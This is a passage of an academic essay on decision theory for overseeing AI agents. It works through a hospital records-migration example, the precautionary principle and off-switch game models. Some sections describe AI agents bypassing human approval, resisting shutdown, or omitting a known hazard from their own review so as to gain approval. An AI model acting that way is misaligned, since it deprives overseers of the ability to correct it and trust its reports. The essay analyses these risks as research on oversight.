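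Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that Mahtani's cases combine two separate steps. A person should first work out how her set of possibilities has changed, and only then extend her beliefs to the new set. The overseer would first recognise that "fault" now divides into two kinds. She could then keep the ratio of no fault to fault at 9 to 1 and divide the 10% between the two kinds. This gives the right answer in the hospital, though the answer depends mostly on the first step, which depends on her judgement.

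Schipper (2025) explains apparent violations differently. A person who is even slightly unsure of her probabilities may also hold a second set, and a discovery may lead her to switch to it. To an outsider she seems to break the rule, although she has applied it to each set. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, says that epistemologists still lack a satisfactory answer to that question. Keeping the old ratios seems a reasonable starting point for the overseer, provided she first asks whether the discovery bears on some of the old possibilities more than others.

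Many philosophers think orthodox Bayesianism cannot handle growing awareness because it would need catch-all propositions, which they consider defective. De Canson argues that this is a mistake, and that becoming more aware means learning to distinguish possibilities one previously lumped together. On this view, the overseer's beliefs already covered the possibility of corrupted drug doses, and becoming more aware lets her single it out.

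### Different unknowns and different attitudes

The formula above gives every unforeseen consequence the same utility, whichever action brings it about. Vierø (2022) later dropped this assumption in *Lost in objective translation*, pointing out that someone may expect pleasant surprises from artificial intelligence in radiology and unpleasant ones from artificial intelligence in warfare. In her revised formula, the utility of the unknown can vary with both the action and the state.

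Vierø gives the example of two vaccines with identical scientific descriptions. A patient expects an unknown benefit from one and an unknown harm from the other, so he prefers the first vaccine to none, and none to the second. An observer who records both as "vaccine" will conclude that the patient is irrational. Vierø tests for such attitudes by looking for a strict preference between two options that are the same in every describable respect. The test can reveal that a person has more than one unknown in mind, but not how many. However, allowing different utilities for different unknowns also lets an overseer justify approving or refusing almost any proposal by choosing a suitable utility for its unknowns.

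*A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness* (Walker and Dietz, 2018) models unforeseen possibilities without including an unknown consequence. People in the model know the range of possible results, but the states they can describe are too coarse to determine which one will occur. An oil trader can imagine peace or war in the Middle East. If there is peace, she thinks the price could be anything from $70 to $115 a barrel, depending on something she knows she has not thought of. She can also bet on a horse that will win if it has recovered from an injury and lose if it hasn't. She would rather bet $100 on the horse winning than on a high oil price, and she would also rather bet on the horse losing than on a low oil price. No single set of probabilities can explain both preferences, but she may simply prefer bets she understands.

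Walker and Dietz call this ignorance aversion. In their formula, a person applies a function φ to every result she thinks possible in each state, and averages the values for that state. She then applies a second function u to each average, and weights the answers by the states' probabilities. She is ignorance averse when u is convex, meaning that it curves upwards.

Suppose φ takes the square root and u squares the result, so she is neutral towards ordinary risk. A fair coin toss for 0 or 100 is worth 50 to her. If 0 and 100 are equally likely for reasons she cannot describe, the average of the square roots is 5, and squaring that makes the prospect worth only 25.

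This approach suits the hospital case well. The overseer could say that the fault, if it occurs, has an 80% chance of resulting in −10 and a 20% chance of resulting in −590, for reasons she doesn't know. Approval is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−126) = −3.6, the same as in the full game, without any ignorance aversion. But she has to include −590 in her range of results, and she won't if it has never occurred to her that moving records could hurt a patient. Ignorance aversion would lower her valuation somewhat, but Walker and Dietz present it as an attitude a person may have, not one she ought to have.

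*Ambiguity and awareness* (Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin, 2019) represents a gap in a person's awareness by giving her several sets of probabilities at once. In a variant of the hospital case, a forgotten setting raises the chance of the fault from 5% to 60%. An overseer unaware of the setting would treat every probability from 5% to 60% as a candidate. Approval would be worth 9 at the lowest probability and −2 at the highest, so she would refuse if she judged by the worst case. If she then learned that the setting exists and has a 20% chance of being on, the ambiguity would disappear even before anyone checked the setting. She would have a single probability, 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%, and approval would be worth 6.8.

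It is hard to see how she could arrive at 5% and 60% without knowing about the setting that produces them. The model also covers only options whose results depend on things the person is aware of. In the original hospital case, the fault has a 10% chance whether or not the hidden connection exists, so she would have a single probability and see no ambiguity. The model would not cover the drug doses at all. Grant and colleagues themselves distinguish the coarse awareness they study from the kind that leads to surprises.

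### The threshold for approving the migration

For the hospital, it is simplest to give the catch-all a chance e and a loss M if the overseer approves, and a value of 0 if she shuts the agent down. Approval is then right only if

(1 − e) × 8 > e × M

or, equivalently, only if M is less than 8 × (1 − e) / e.

| Chance of something unforeseen (e) | Approval is right only if the loss (M) is below |
|---|---|
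| 0.1% | 7,992 |
| 1% | 792 |
| 5% | 152 |
| 20% | 32 |

Someone who could see the full game could work out e and M, but the values depend on what the catch-all covers. If it covers every case with a hidden connection, e is 20%. The average result in those cases is −50, so M is 50, which is above the threshold of 32. If it covers only outcomes that were not on the overseer's list, as in Karni and Vierø's approach, e is 2% and M is 590, which is above the threshold of 392. She should shut the agent down on either reading. But if she mixed the two readings and used an e of 2% with an M of 50, she would wrongly approve, because 50 is below the threshold of 392.

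Her own evidence about e is limited. Estimating e from twelve oversights in forty jobs gives 30% and a threshold of about 19. But an oversight need not lead to an unlisted outcome. If only one of the twelve did, e would be 2.5% and the threshold 312. Even forty jobs without an unlisted outcome would only let her be about 95% confident that e is below 7%. To be equally confident that e is below 1%, she would need about 300 such jobs, all similar to the current one.

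M is even harder to estimate, because rare cases can dominate the average. Suppose that 99 in 100 unforeseen outcomes cause a loss of 50 and the hundredth causes a loss of 20,000. The average loss is about 250, but an overseer who had experienced fifty of these outcomes would more likely than not have seen only losses of 50. If e is 5%, she would approve based on her experience, but would refuse if she knew the true average.

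Setting M from the outcomes already on the overseer's list seems far too lenient, because she worries that the worst outcome is missing from it. Walker and Dietz describe a model by Alon (2015) in which a person adds one unforeseen state and assumes that each option does as badly there as in the worst state on her list. For the hospital, this makes M equal to 10, and approval is right unless e exceeds 44%.

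The calculation is still useful when she can put a limit on one of the numbers. If she knows that the hospital cannot lose more than 100, she can approve if e is below about 7%. Without such a limit, her choice of numbers mostly determines the answer. The inequality still helps two overseers who disagree find out whether they differ about the chance of a surprise or about the loss it would cause.

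### Unforeseen consequences of shutting down

An obvious objection to the calculation is that it gives shutdown a value of exactly 0, and so ignores any surprises that stopping the agent could bring. Precautions can cause unforeseen harm. Karni and Vierø recount how French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever.

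If something unlisted is equally likely after either action, and equally bad, the catch-all cancels out. Approval is worth (1 − e) × 8 − e × M, shutdown is worth −e × M, and approval is better whatever e and M are, as long as e is below 100%. So the catch-all favours caution only if it weighs more heavily on one side. Let d be the chance of something unforeseen after a shutdown and L the resulting loss. Approval is then right if

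(1 − e) × 8 + d × L > e × M

A small d can reverse the decision. If e is 5% and M is 200, approval falls short by 2.4. If L is also 200, a d of just over 1.2% is enough to overcome that shortfall.

Approval may also bring unforeseen benefits. Vierø mentions sildenafil, which was being tested as a treatment for high blood pressure in the lungs when an unexpected side effect led to its main use, as Viagra. An overseer who counts only the unpleasant surprises approval might bring has assumed from the start that she should withhold it.

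One reply is that the older option has a track record. In Karni and Vierø's example of two medicines, the patient gives no weight to unknown side effects of the older one because it has been in use for some time and none have appeared. Similarly, the hospital's old records system may have run for years, while nobody has seen this agent carry out a migration. That difference is a good reason to make d smaller than e, but only if shutting the agent down leaves things as they were. Stopping it halfway through, with some records in each system, would be as new to the hospital as letting it finish.

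The overseer can also argue that a shutdown is easier to reverse than a wrong dose, which she cannot take back. If stopping the agent leads to an unforeseen problem, she can restart it, which keeps L small as long as the harm arrives slowly enough for her to notice it.

Once she approves, the agent acts on possibilities she cannot see, so its choices partly determine which of the outcomes missing from her list occur. If its aims differ from the hospital's, it may steer towards outcomes she would have rejected, and she should raise M. If it shares the hospital's aims and is competent, it will tend to avoid such outcomes, and M could be small or even negative. The weight she puts on the catch-all should therefore depend heavily on what she knows about the agent's aims.

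## Decision models of the precautionary default

An overseer who cannot estimate how likely or how bad an unforeseen outcome is may prefer a rule that requires neither estimate. The best-known candidate is the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) reports that German policymakers were already using a forerunner of it in the mid-1970s and that at least fourteen international documents have since included some version of it. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, goes further by calling for precautions even where nobody has established cause and effect and by placing the burden of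 proof on whoever proposes the activity.

Both declarations concern threats that somebody has already raised. Grant and Quiggin apply the principle to hazards that the decision maker has not thought of. They argue that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks will make poorly understood options look better than they are, and that a precautionary rule can offset this bias.

### The project, the study and the missing hazard

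The hospital case follows their model, in which an optional study reveals which kind of hazard a project has, but not whether the damage will occur. A reviewer who paid the fee of 1 would learn whether the hospital has the hidden pump connection, but the chance of the fault would still be 10%.

Someone who could see the full game would compare three plans:

- Approving without a review is worth −3.6, as before.
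- Always refusing is worth 0.
- Reviewing first, and approving only if there is no hidden connection, is worth 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 7 = 5.4.

The 7 is the 8 from the overseer's original calculation minus the fee of 1. If the review finds the connection, approval would be worth 10 − 0.1 × 600 − 1 = −51, so she refuses and loses only the fee.

In the overseer's perceived game, the worst of these plans looks best. She needs a rule that leads her away from that plan even if she doesn't see the connection.

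Grant and Quiggin assume that she suspects, on the inductive grounds described earlier, that her list is incomplete. They represent this suspicion by adding branches to her decision tree for hazards she cannot name. If she approves the project on one of these branches, the payoff is a question mark. If she refuses, she knows the payoff, which is 0 without a review and −1 with one, whatever the hazard is. Their two versions of the precautionary principle rely on this difference.

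### The Strong Form

A secure rule is a course of action whose result does not depend on any possibility missing from the decision maker's list. In the hospital, the secure rule is to refuse without a review. A secure rule can still involve risk, but only from possibilities on the list. Grant and Quiggin set its expected value to 0 and measure other plans against it.

A plan is "subject to unfavourable surprises" if induction supports the claim that something the overseer has not considered could leave her with less than 0. Whenever a secure rule exists, the Strong Form of the principle excludes every such plan.

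This rules out approving the migration straight away. It also rules out the review, because if the reviewer found something new and the overseer then refused, she would end up with −1, less than if she had refused at the start. The only remaining plan is to refuse without a review.

By Proposition 1, if induction supports the existence of unfavourable surprises, the Strong Form is ecologically rational if and only if the naive plan has a negative expected value in the full game. This is because the Strong Form leaves her with the secure rule, which is worth 0 in the full game. It therefore beats the naive plan exactly when that plan is worth less than 0, as it is in the hospital example.

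The proposition does little more than restate the definition, and the overseer cannot check whether its condition holds. Suppose the hidden connection would cause a loss of 100 instead of 600. She would have the same past surprises and the same question marks in her decision tree, so under the Strong Form she would still refuse. But approval would now be worth 10 − 0.02 × 100 − 0.08 × 20 = 6.4, which she would forgo. In general, with a hidden loss of H, approval is worth 8.4 − 0.02 × H, so a strict ban is better only when H exceeds 420, which is 21 times the loss from the fault she knows about.

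### The Modified Form

Grant and Quiggin find it somewhat perverse that a rule for situations people don't fully understand should stop them from finding out more. They therefore make an exception for plans with a fallback option, a later way out that puts a known limit on the loss from a surprise. To qualify, such a plan must gain more if there is no surprise than it can lose if there is one. Reviewing first qualifies because it gains 7 if the reviewer finds nothing new and loses 1 if he finds something. If the review fee were 4, it would gain 4 in the first case and lose 4 in the second, so it would not qualify.

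The Modified Form excludes plans subject to unfavourable surprises unless the overseer can modify them to include a fallback option. Like the Strong Form, it applies only if a secure rule exists. She can use it without seeing the full game, because she already knows the 7 and the 1.

Proposition 2 states that if a fallback option exists, the Modified Form does better than the Strong Form whenever an unfavourable surprise is less likely than not. Let G be the gain without a surprise, c the most she can lose if there is one, and π the probability of a surprise. In the full game, the plan with the fallback is worth at least

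(1 − π) × G − π × c

If π is below one half, this is greater than (G − c) / 2, which is positive because G must exceed c for the fallback to qualify. The Strong Form is worth 0, so the Modified Form is better.

In the hospital example, π is the 20% chance that the reviewer finds a connection, not the 2% chance that the connection exists and the fault also occurs. The formula gives 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 1 = 5.4, as before.

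The condition in Proposition 2 is sufficient but not necessary. The plan with the fallback beats the ban whenever π is below G / (G + c), which is 7/8 for the hospital. The review would therefore be worth its fee even if 85 in every 100 hospitals had a hidden connection. With a fee of 3, the limit would be 5/8. A limit of one half works for every fallback option, including those that only just qualify.

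But the proposition compares the two precautionary rules only with each other. Whether either is better than approving at once depends on the size of the hidden loss.

| Loss from the hidden connection | Approve without a review | Always refuse | Review first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 150 | 5.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 420 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 600 | −3.6 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 6,000 | −111.6 | 0 | 5.4 |

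At a loss of 100, approval is worth 6.4, the review 5.4, and refusal 0. An overseer who learned of the connection would value approval at 10 − 0.1 × 100 = 0, the same as refusal, so the review could not help her choose better. It is worth less than approval because of its fee.

This points to a better argument for the Modified Form than Proposition 2. The overseer loses at most the fee of 1 if she reviews unnecessarily, provided she still approves when the reviewer finds something harmless, but there is no limit to what she can lose if she wrongly approves without a review. She can see this without knowing the size of the hidden loss, although she still needs some reason to think a large one is possible. Otherwise she would pay for a review before every routine job.

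The argument also requires the overseer to discover the surprise before she commits herself. *Carbon Pricing and the Precautionary Principle* (Quiggin 2013) suggests a pilot project as another kind of fallback. Letting the agent migrate one ward first would limit the damage during the pilot, but it would reveal the pump connection only if the fault occurred on that ward. If the fault has a 10% chance there too, nine pilots in ten will go smoothly even in a hospital with the connection, and she will then extend the migration to every other ward. A better pilot would use an empty ward, where engineers could cause faults on purpose and see what else stopped working.

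### Whether the principle forbids everything

Sunstein accepts weak versions of the principle, which he considers truisms that are useful against people who demand certain proof of harm. He objects to the version that requires strict regulation of any scientifically plausible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. In his view, this version "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", because each creates some risk. One of his examples is a proposal to tighten the American limit on arsenic in drinking water. Arsenic might have killed more than a hundred people a year under the old limit, but the new one might have saved as few as five, at a cost of over $200 million a year. Sunstein adds that large expenditures can themselves damage people's health.

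He argues that people find the principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, and many think nature is benign, so leaving things alone seems safe.

Grant and Quiggin reply that the principle applies only when a secure rule exists, and they accept that without one it might well rule out every decision. In the hospital case, refusal is secure because the model gives it a value of 0 in every state. This answers the charge of incoherence, but someone must still show that a real option is secure, and Sunstein could reasonably say that people who call an option secure have often just stopped looking at its risks. If every option could bring unforeseen harm, none is secure, neither form excludes anything, and the overseer is left with her naive calculation.

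Quiggin's discussion of climate policy shows that identifying a secure option can take a lot of argument. He defines the status quo as the choice that is free of surprises, if there is one. Continuing existing policies does not qualify, because rising emissions could release methane from the tundra or shut down ocean currents. He chooses stabilising the climate, because economists understand the costs fairly well. His central estimate is about 3% of national income.

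Quiggin also considers what governments could do if warming turned out worse than expected. They could cut emissions much faster, plant trees on a large scale or inject particles into the stratosphere. He estimates that such measures could offset up to 100 parts per million of carbon dioxide. A target of 450 would therefore leave a way back to 350, which he says is generally considered safe, while a higher target would leave less room. He argues that large surprises about costs are unlikely, not impossible, which is a looser standard than the model's. An overseer may have to settle for the same standard, and she cannot assume that shutting an AI down will meet it.

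A later model deals better with the lack of a secure option. Grant and Quiggin (2014), in *A preference model for choice subject to surprise*, describe preferences that would lead a person to follow the two forms. They add an unforeseen harm, worse than any known result, and an unforeseen benefit, better than any known result. The person then sorts her options into three groups:

- Options that could bring the unforeseen harm rank lowest, even if they could also bring the unforeseen benefit.
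- Options that could bring neither come next.
- Options that could bring only the unforeseen benefit rank highest.

Within each group, the overseer compares options by treating any unforeseen harm as equal to the worst known result and any unforeseen benefit as equal to the best known result. If all her options could bring unforeseen harm, they all fall into the lowest group, and she can still choose among them.

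The drawback is that no known benefit can lift an option out of the lowest group. In Karni and Vierø's theory, the unforeseen has a probability and a finite utility, so a large enough gain can outweigh it. Here, the person cannot narrow down the probability of a surprise at all. An overseer with these preferences would turn down a migration worth 10 million if she thought it could bring unforeseen harm in some state she did not dismiss. Turning it down seems much harder to defend than paying 1 for a review.

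Some philosophers would call such preferences irrational. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) examines a theorem by Peterson, who argues that the principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. One of these requirements is that some reduction in the chance of a catastrophe can always make up for a worse prospect of ordinary benefits, and that some improvement in that prospect can always make up for a greater chance of catastrophe. Boyer-Kassem replies that people may call an outcome catastrophic because they think no benefit could compensate for it. He also points out that three of the theorem's four premises require the decision maker to know every possible state. The theorem therefore does not apply to an overseer whose list of possible states is incomplete.

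### Precaution as a way of keeping options open

Many economists defend precaution without mentioning unawareness. They argue that it makes sense to avoid irreversible steps when scientists will soon know more. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, test this idea in a two-period model. People consume a good that may turn out to be toxic. Part of what they consume in the first period stays in the environment, and the damage in the second period is proportional to this remainder plus what they consume then. Scientists learn more about the good's toxicity between periods. The question is whether people should consume less in the first period because they expect better information later.

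Expecting better information gives people a reason to consume more now, because they will be better able to adjust their consumption later. But the news may be very bad, and then they will wish they had consumed less. Gollier and colleagues find that the net effect depends on two features of the utility function v. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much people dislike risk. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly they want to save when the future becomes riskier. For small risks, and for risks with only two possible levels of damage, better information reduces consumption now if P is greater than 2A, and increases it if P is less than 2A.

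For a common utility function with constant relative risk aversion γ and consumption c, absolute risk aversion A is γ/c and absolute prudence P is (γ + 1)/c. P therefore exceeds 2A only if γ is below 1. Estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence does not settle whether people should be cautious. In a simulation with γ equal to 0.5, better information cuts first-period consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 if people cannot remove the toxic stock. When γ is 2 and people can remove the stock, better information increases consumption. In a later chapter, Gollier and Treich concede that the advice to preserve flexibility has "a weak economic basis" because of such competing effects.

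This defence would apply to an overseer who is waiting for test logs on the fault she already knows about. It gives her no reason to pay for the review, because people in the model start with a probability for every level of damage, and learning only refines those probabilities.

The two defences also differ about attitudes to risk. The hospital overseer is risk neutral throughout, and the review still beats approval by 9 in the full game. The case for the Modified Form therefore depends on whether she has missed something and whether the review would find it, not on how prudent or risk averse she is.

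### Moving the burden of proof to the proponent

The person who wants a project to go ahead is often not the person who approves it. In Grant and Quiggin's model of this case, the proponent bears none of the damage and decides whether to pay for the study, while the regulator wants the best total result, including the proponent's gains and costs.

Suppose a software supplier proposes the hospital migration and would receive the 10. The overseer will approve if a review finds no hidden connection and refuse if it finds one. The results then depend on what she does when there is no review.

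| Overseer's rule without a review | Supplier's choice | Supplier's expected result | Expected total result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | no review | 10 | −3.6 |
| Approve | review | 7 | 5.4 |
| Refuse | no review | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | review | 7 | 5.4 |

If the overseer refuses by default, the supplier does better with a review, whereas he would do better without one if she approved by default. Refusing by default therefore gives him a reason to look for hazards, so she does not need to become better at thinking of them herself.

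The supplier may not know about the hidden connection either. Grant and Quiggin consider what happens when one or both parties suspect a gap. If only the regulator does, a proponent who doesn't anticipate her rule skips the study and is surprised when she refuses, while one who does anticipate it pays for the study, confident that it will find nothing. If both suspect a gap, a proponent who follows the Strong Form will not risk the cost of the study, so the project ends. One who follows the Modified Form pays for it as long as the benefit minus the fee is greater than the fee, as it is in the hospital's case (9 against 1). The overseer should therefore announce her rule in advance and keep reviews cheap enough that a cautious supplier will still pay for one.

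Shifting the burden can also produce too many studies. The supplier would pay up to 0.8 × 10 = 8 for a review, because he does not bear the damage from the ordinary fault. Counting that damage, the review is worth only 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so at a fee of 7 he would commission one that cost more than it was worth. Sunstein cites Jonathan Wiener, who warns that shifting the burden can lead to overregulation but supports the shift because the proponent is best placed to produce the information.

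### When the AI carries out the study

An AI agent may be in an even better position than a supplier to produce the information, since it can examine far more of the hospital's systems. But if the overseer refuses the migration unless the agent writes the review, she may still not learn the true result. Grant and Quiggin assume that once the proponent pays for the study, the regulator becomes aware of the full game and sees the true result. That is a fair assumption when independent engineers trace the cables and explain what they find, but it may be false if the agent runs the study or if the overseer cannot follow it.

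Suppose the agent's report reveals the hidden connection, when there is one, with probability q. If the report leaves it out, the overseer approves, and her expected result in such a hospital is −51. The plan is then worth

0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × [q × (−1) + (1 − q) × (−51)] = 10q − 4.6

With a perfect report, this is 5.4, as before. The study beats refusing only if q is above 46%, or above 95% if the hidden loss were 6,000 instead of 600. The overseer does not know the size of the loss, so she cannot work out which threshold applies. An unreliable study is not a fallback option by Grant and Quiggin's definition, because it puts no known limit on what she can lose.

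The agent might omit the connection because it is unaware of it, or because it wants the migration to go ahead. In the second case, the precautionary default can make matters worse. Unlike a supplier who pays for independent engineers and cannot choose what they find, an agent that writes its own report can obtain approval by leaving things out, and a rule of refusing without a clean report gives it a reason to do so. The report also takes the agent very little effort to produce, so much of the work of a review passes to the overseer who has to read and check it.

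She faces a different problem if the report is complete but she cannot understand it. It might list the pump connection under a technical name in an appendix, leaving her as unaware of the danger as before. The Modified Form still helps if she treats a report she cannot follow as no report at all. Suppose she can follow a fraction f of the reports on hospitals with no hidden connection, refuses in all other cases, and still pays the fee of 1. The plan is then worth 0.8 × f × 8 − 1 = 6.4f − 1. This is 2.2 if she can follow half of those reports, and it stays positive if she can follow at least about one in six. When there is a hidden connection, she loses at most the fee, provided she can tell when she has not understood the report. Experiments are needed to find out whether an AI's explanations help people recognize when they have not understood.

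Refusing whatever she cannot follow does not protect the overseer from omissions, because a report that leaves out the connection will probably be easier to follow than one that includes it. She can still benefit from the agent's report without trusting the agent, by having an engineer check the leads in it. But if the report lists no other hazards, she should not take that as evidence that there are none unless someone independent of the agent has also searched for them.

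## Game models of shutdown when the AI has thought of more

In the cases so far, the overseer's refusals have always taken effect. But an AI agent may be able to act without her permission, or stop her from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors built a game to find out when an AI would have reason to leave the decision to a human. Later models add information that the AI has and the human lacks.

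### Why an AI might wait for permission

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can tell her its plan and wait while she either allows it or switches the robot off. Or it can switch itself off. The plan gives her a utility of U, which may be positive or negative, and switching off gives her 0. The robot's only aim is to maximize her utility. She knows U, but the robot does not.

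*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. A robot, Rob, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice wants the hotel, in which case it is worth 30 to her on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, so Rob should ask.

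In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the chance that the human allows a plan worth U to her. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative, which for Rob gives 18 − 10 = 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if she is rational, meaning that she allows the plan exactly when U is at least 0. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad for her, even if it is almost sure the plan is good. If Rob believed the hotel was worth between −10 and 90, booking would be worth 40 and asking 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

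The result holds only if her answer is evidence about U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options, and the robot would have no reason to preserve the switch.

### How easily the incentive disappears

When Rob is confident, asking gains only 0.5. If the interruption cost Alice 1, Rob would do better to book without asking. Neth shows that a small chance of a wrong answer has the same effect. Alice may lie about what she wants or deceive herself, or Rob may mishear her. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below the 40 from booking without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. If Rob were more confident, an even smaller chance of error would make asking the worse choice.

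Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should not always defer to a human. For example, they say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a toddler an off switch. In their model, a robot that is certain of the human's wishes will defer only if she never makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too sure of what the human wants and knows that she is irrational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error.

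Neth also questions whether every AI would want to learn from the human. A robot that gave extra weight to the worst case might avoid information that could mislead it. Even a robot that valued information might not defer, because deferring means doing what the human decides. With a 2% chance of error, Rob would lose nothing by hearing Alice's answer, but would book the hotel whatever she said. One could reply that a robot with sensible beliefs would be right to ignore her in such a case. Neth answers that the game was meant to protect people from robots whose designers had misjudged human wishes, and designers are as likely to give a robot the wrong beliefs about those wishes as the wrong goal.

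This objection seems right to me about guarantees, but an AI that is really unsure what people want still has the basic incentive.

### An AI with information of its own

Alice knows everything that matters about the hotel, but an overseer often knows less than the AI about what its plan would do. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models this case by letting the human and her AI assistant each see only part of the situation. The two still share one payoff, the human is rational, and asking her carries no penalty.

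In their File Deletion game, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains a piece of code that is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these results:

| Her operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
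|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2, so she agrees. Since each version is equally likely, the pair earn 1 on average.

The human and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits for her answer only when the code is modern. She still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. Legacy code now yields 3 on version 1.0, a gain they previously missed, and −1 on version 2.0, where running it is a small mistake. Modern code yields 0 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. The four cases are equally likely, so the average is 7/4. No other joint policy does as well, so even an assistant whose goals exactly match a rational human's may have reason to bypass her.

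Garber and colleagues' Proposition 4.3 shows that if the assistant's observations add nothing to the human's, at least one optimal joint policy has the assistant always wait. If the human's observations add nothing to the assistant's, at least one optimal joint policy has the assistant never wait. Both results hold even if neither side sees everything. The original off-switch game is an example of the first case, because the human knows her own wishes and the robot knows nothing that she doesn't.

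Garber and colleagues show that the assistant may wait less often as the human learns more. In a second version of their game, the operating system may be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code may be type A or B.

| Her operating system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always wait for her approval. She agrees on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant should run type A code without asking and wait only with type B, which she refuses only on version 1.0. The average payoff rises to 4/3, while always waiting would earn 7/6. Seeing the whole number helps her judge type B code, and the assistant benefits most from this by asking her only about that type.

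Giving the assistant less information or letting it send the human more messages can also make it wait less. In one construction, allowing a single extra message changes the assistant from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. But more information and more messages never lower the pair's best possible payoff. An overseer who measured safety by how often an AI asked for permission could therefore mistake an improvement for a decline, or the reverse.

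### Missing data and missing concepts

Garber and colleagues assume that both players in the File Deletion game know the whole structure of the game. The human does not know which code the assistant has, but she knows that there are two types and what each would do on her computer. She lacks data, whereas the hospital overseer has no concept of a hidden pump connection.

More recent models mostly add costs and uncertainty without changing this. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses at each step whether to act or ask, and the off-switch game is a special case. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds that only the human knows what she values and only the AI knows how good its proposal is. Asking and overseeing can both be costly.

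In Tong's example, a warehouse robot plans to grab an item from a high shelf, and its sensors show whether a shelf bracket is damaged. A human operator who minds accidents values the plan at 430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is damaged, and she thinks there is a 30% chance of damage. Her expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot go ahead. If she treats a request for permission as routine, she will approve it. A robot that detects the damage then gains nothing by asking, which lowers the payoff by 100, and the stack falls.

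The accident is avoidable if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, because the operator can then stop the robot whenever it asks. The accident also depends on the robot being unable to withdraw its proposal, which the robot in the off-switch game can do. Tong's operator need not know what a shelf bracket is, but she does assign "the proposal is harmful" a 30% chance and a loss of 840. This is much like a catch-all state whose probability and value she already knows.

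The hospital overseer has no such numbers, so several results fail. In a hospital with the pump connection, the migration is worth −50, but she values it at 8 and approves it. Her approval is not evidence that the plan is good. If the agent knows of the connection and shares the hospital's interests, acting and waiting are both worth −50 to it, because she would approve the plan if it waited. It should therefore switch itself off, which a robot facing a rational human never has reason to do in the original game.

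Better data can also make her worse off. Suppose the chance of the known fault is equally likely to be 10% or 100%. The overall chance is 55%, so she values the migration at 10 − 20 × 0.55 = −1 and refuses. If she first gets an accurate report of which chance is right, half the time it will be 10%, and she will approve a plan that is worth −3.6 in the full game. Her average result falls from 0 to −1.8. Garber and colleagues find something similar for a human who ignores what she could learn from the assistant's decision to wait. They call her unaware of the assistant, but she still has every state in mind.

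The models also assume that both sides know in advance what each message means. Garber and colleagues show that if the assistant can report everything it has seen, it can always leave the decision to the human. This no longer follows if the overseer cannot understand the report.

A warning without an explanation might work better. The overseer could adopt Tong's convention as a rule, refusing whenever the agent asks. If the agent asked in exactly the hospitals that had a connection, the rule would be worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 before subtracting any loss from asking, and she would never need to hear about the pumps. She could not justify the rule from her perceived game, in which the agent has nothing to warn her about. She would also be treating silence as a sign of safety, which is as risky as trusting an agent's report that lists no hazards.

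### When the AI may have other aims

Most of these results assume that the human and the AI want the same thing. Suppose instead that the assistant in the first File Deletion game wants to run code whatever the outcome. If it is free to act, it always does, and the human gets (3 − 5 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1/2 on average. If she can force it to wait, she gets 1 whatever it wants, because she decides by looking at her own operating system. If the assistant shares her interests with probability r, letting it act on legacy code gives her 1.75r + 0.5(1 − r) on average, which exceeds 1 only if r is above 40%.

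So the best joint policy is best only if the human and the assistant share a payoff. Garber and colleagues add that the shared payoff may leave out some of what the human cares about. If it does, an assistant that avoids shutdown to increase that payoff could harm her. This is especially worrying when the overseer has not thought of all the outcomes, because the assistant is unlikely to have learned from her instructions or past choices how much she minds the ones she missed.

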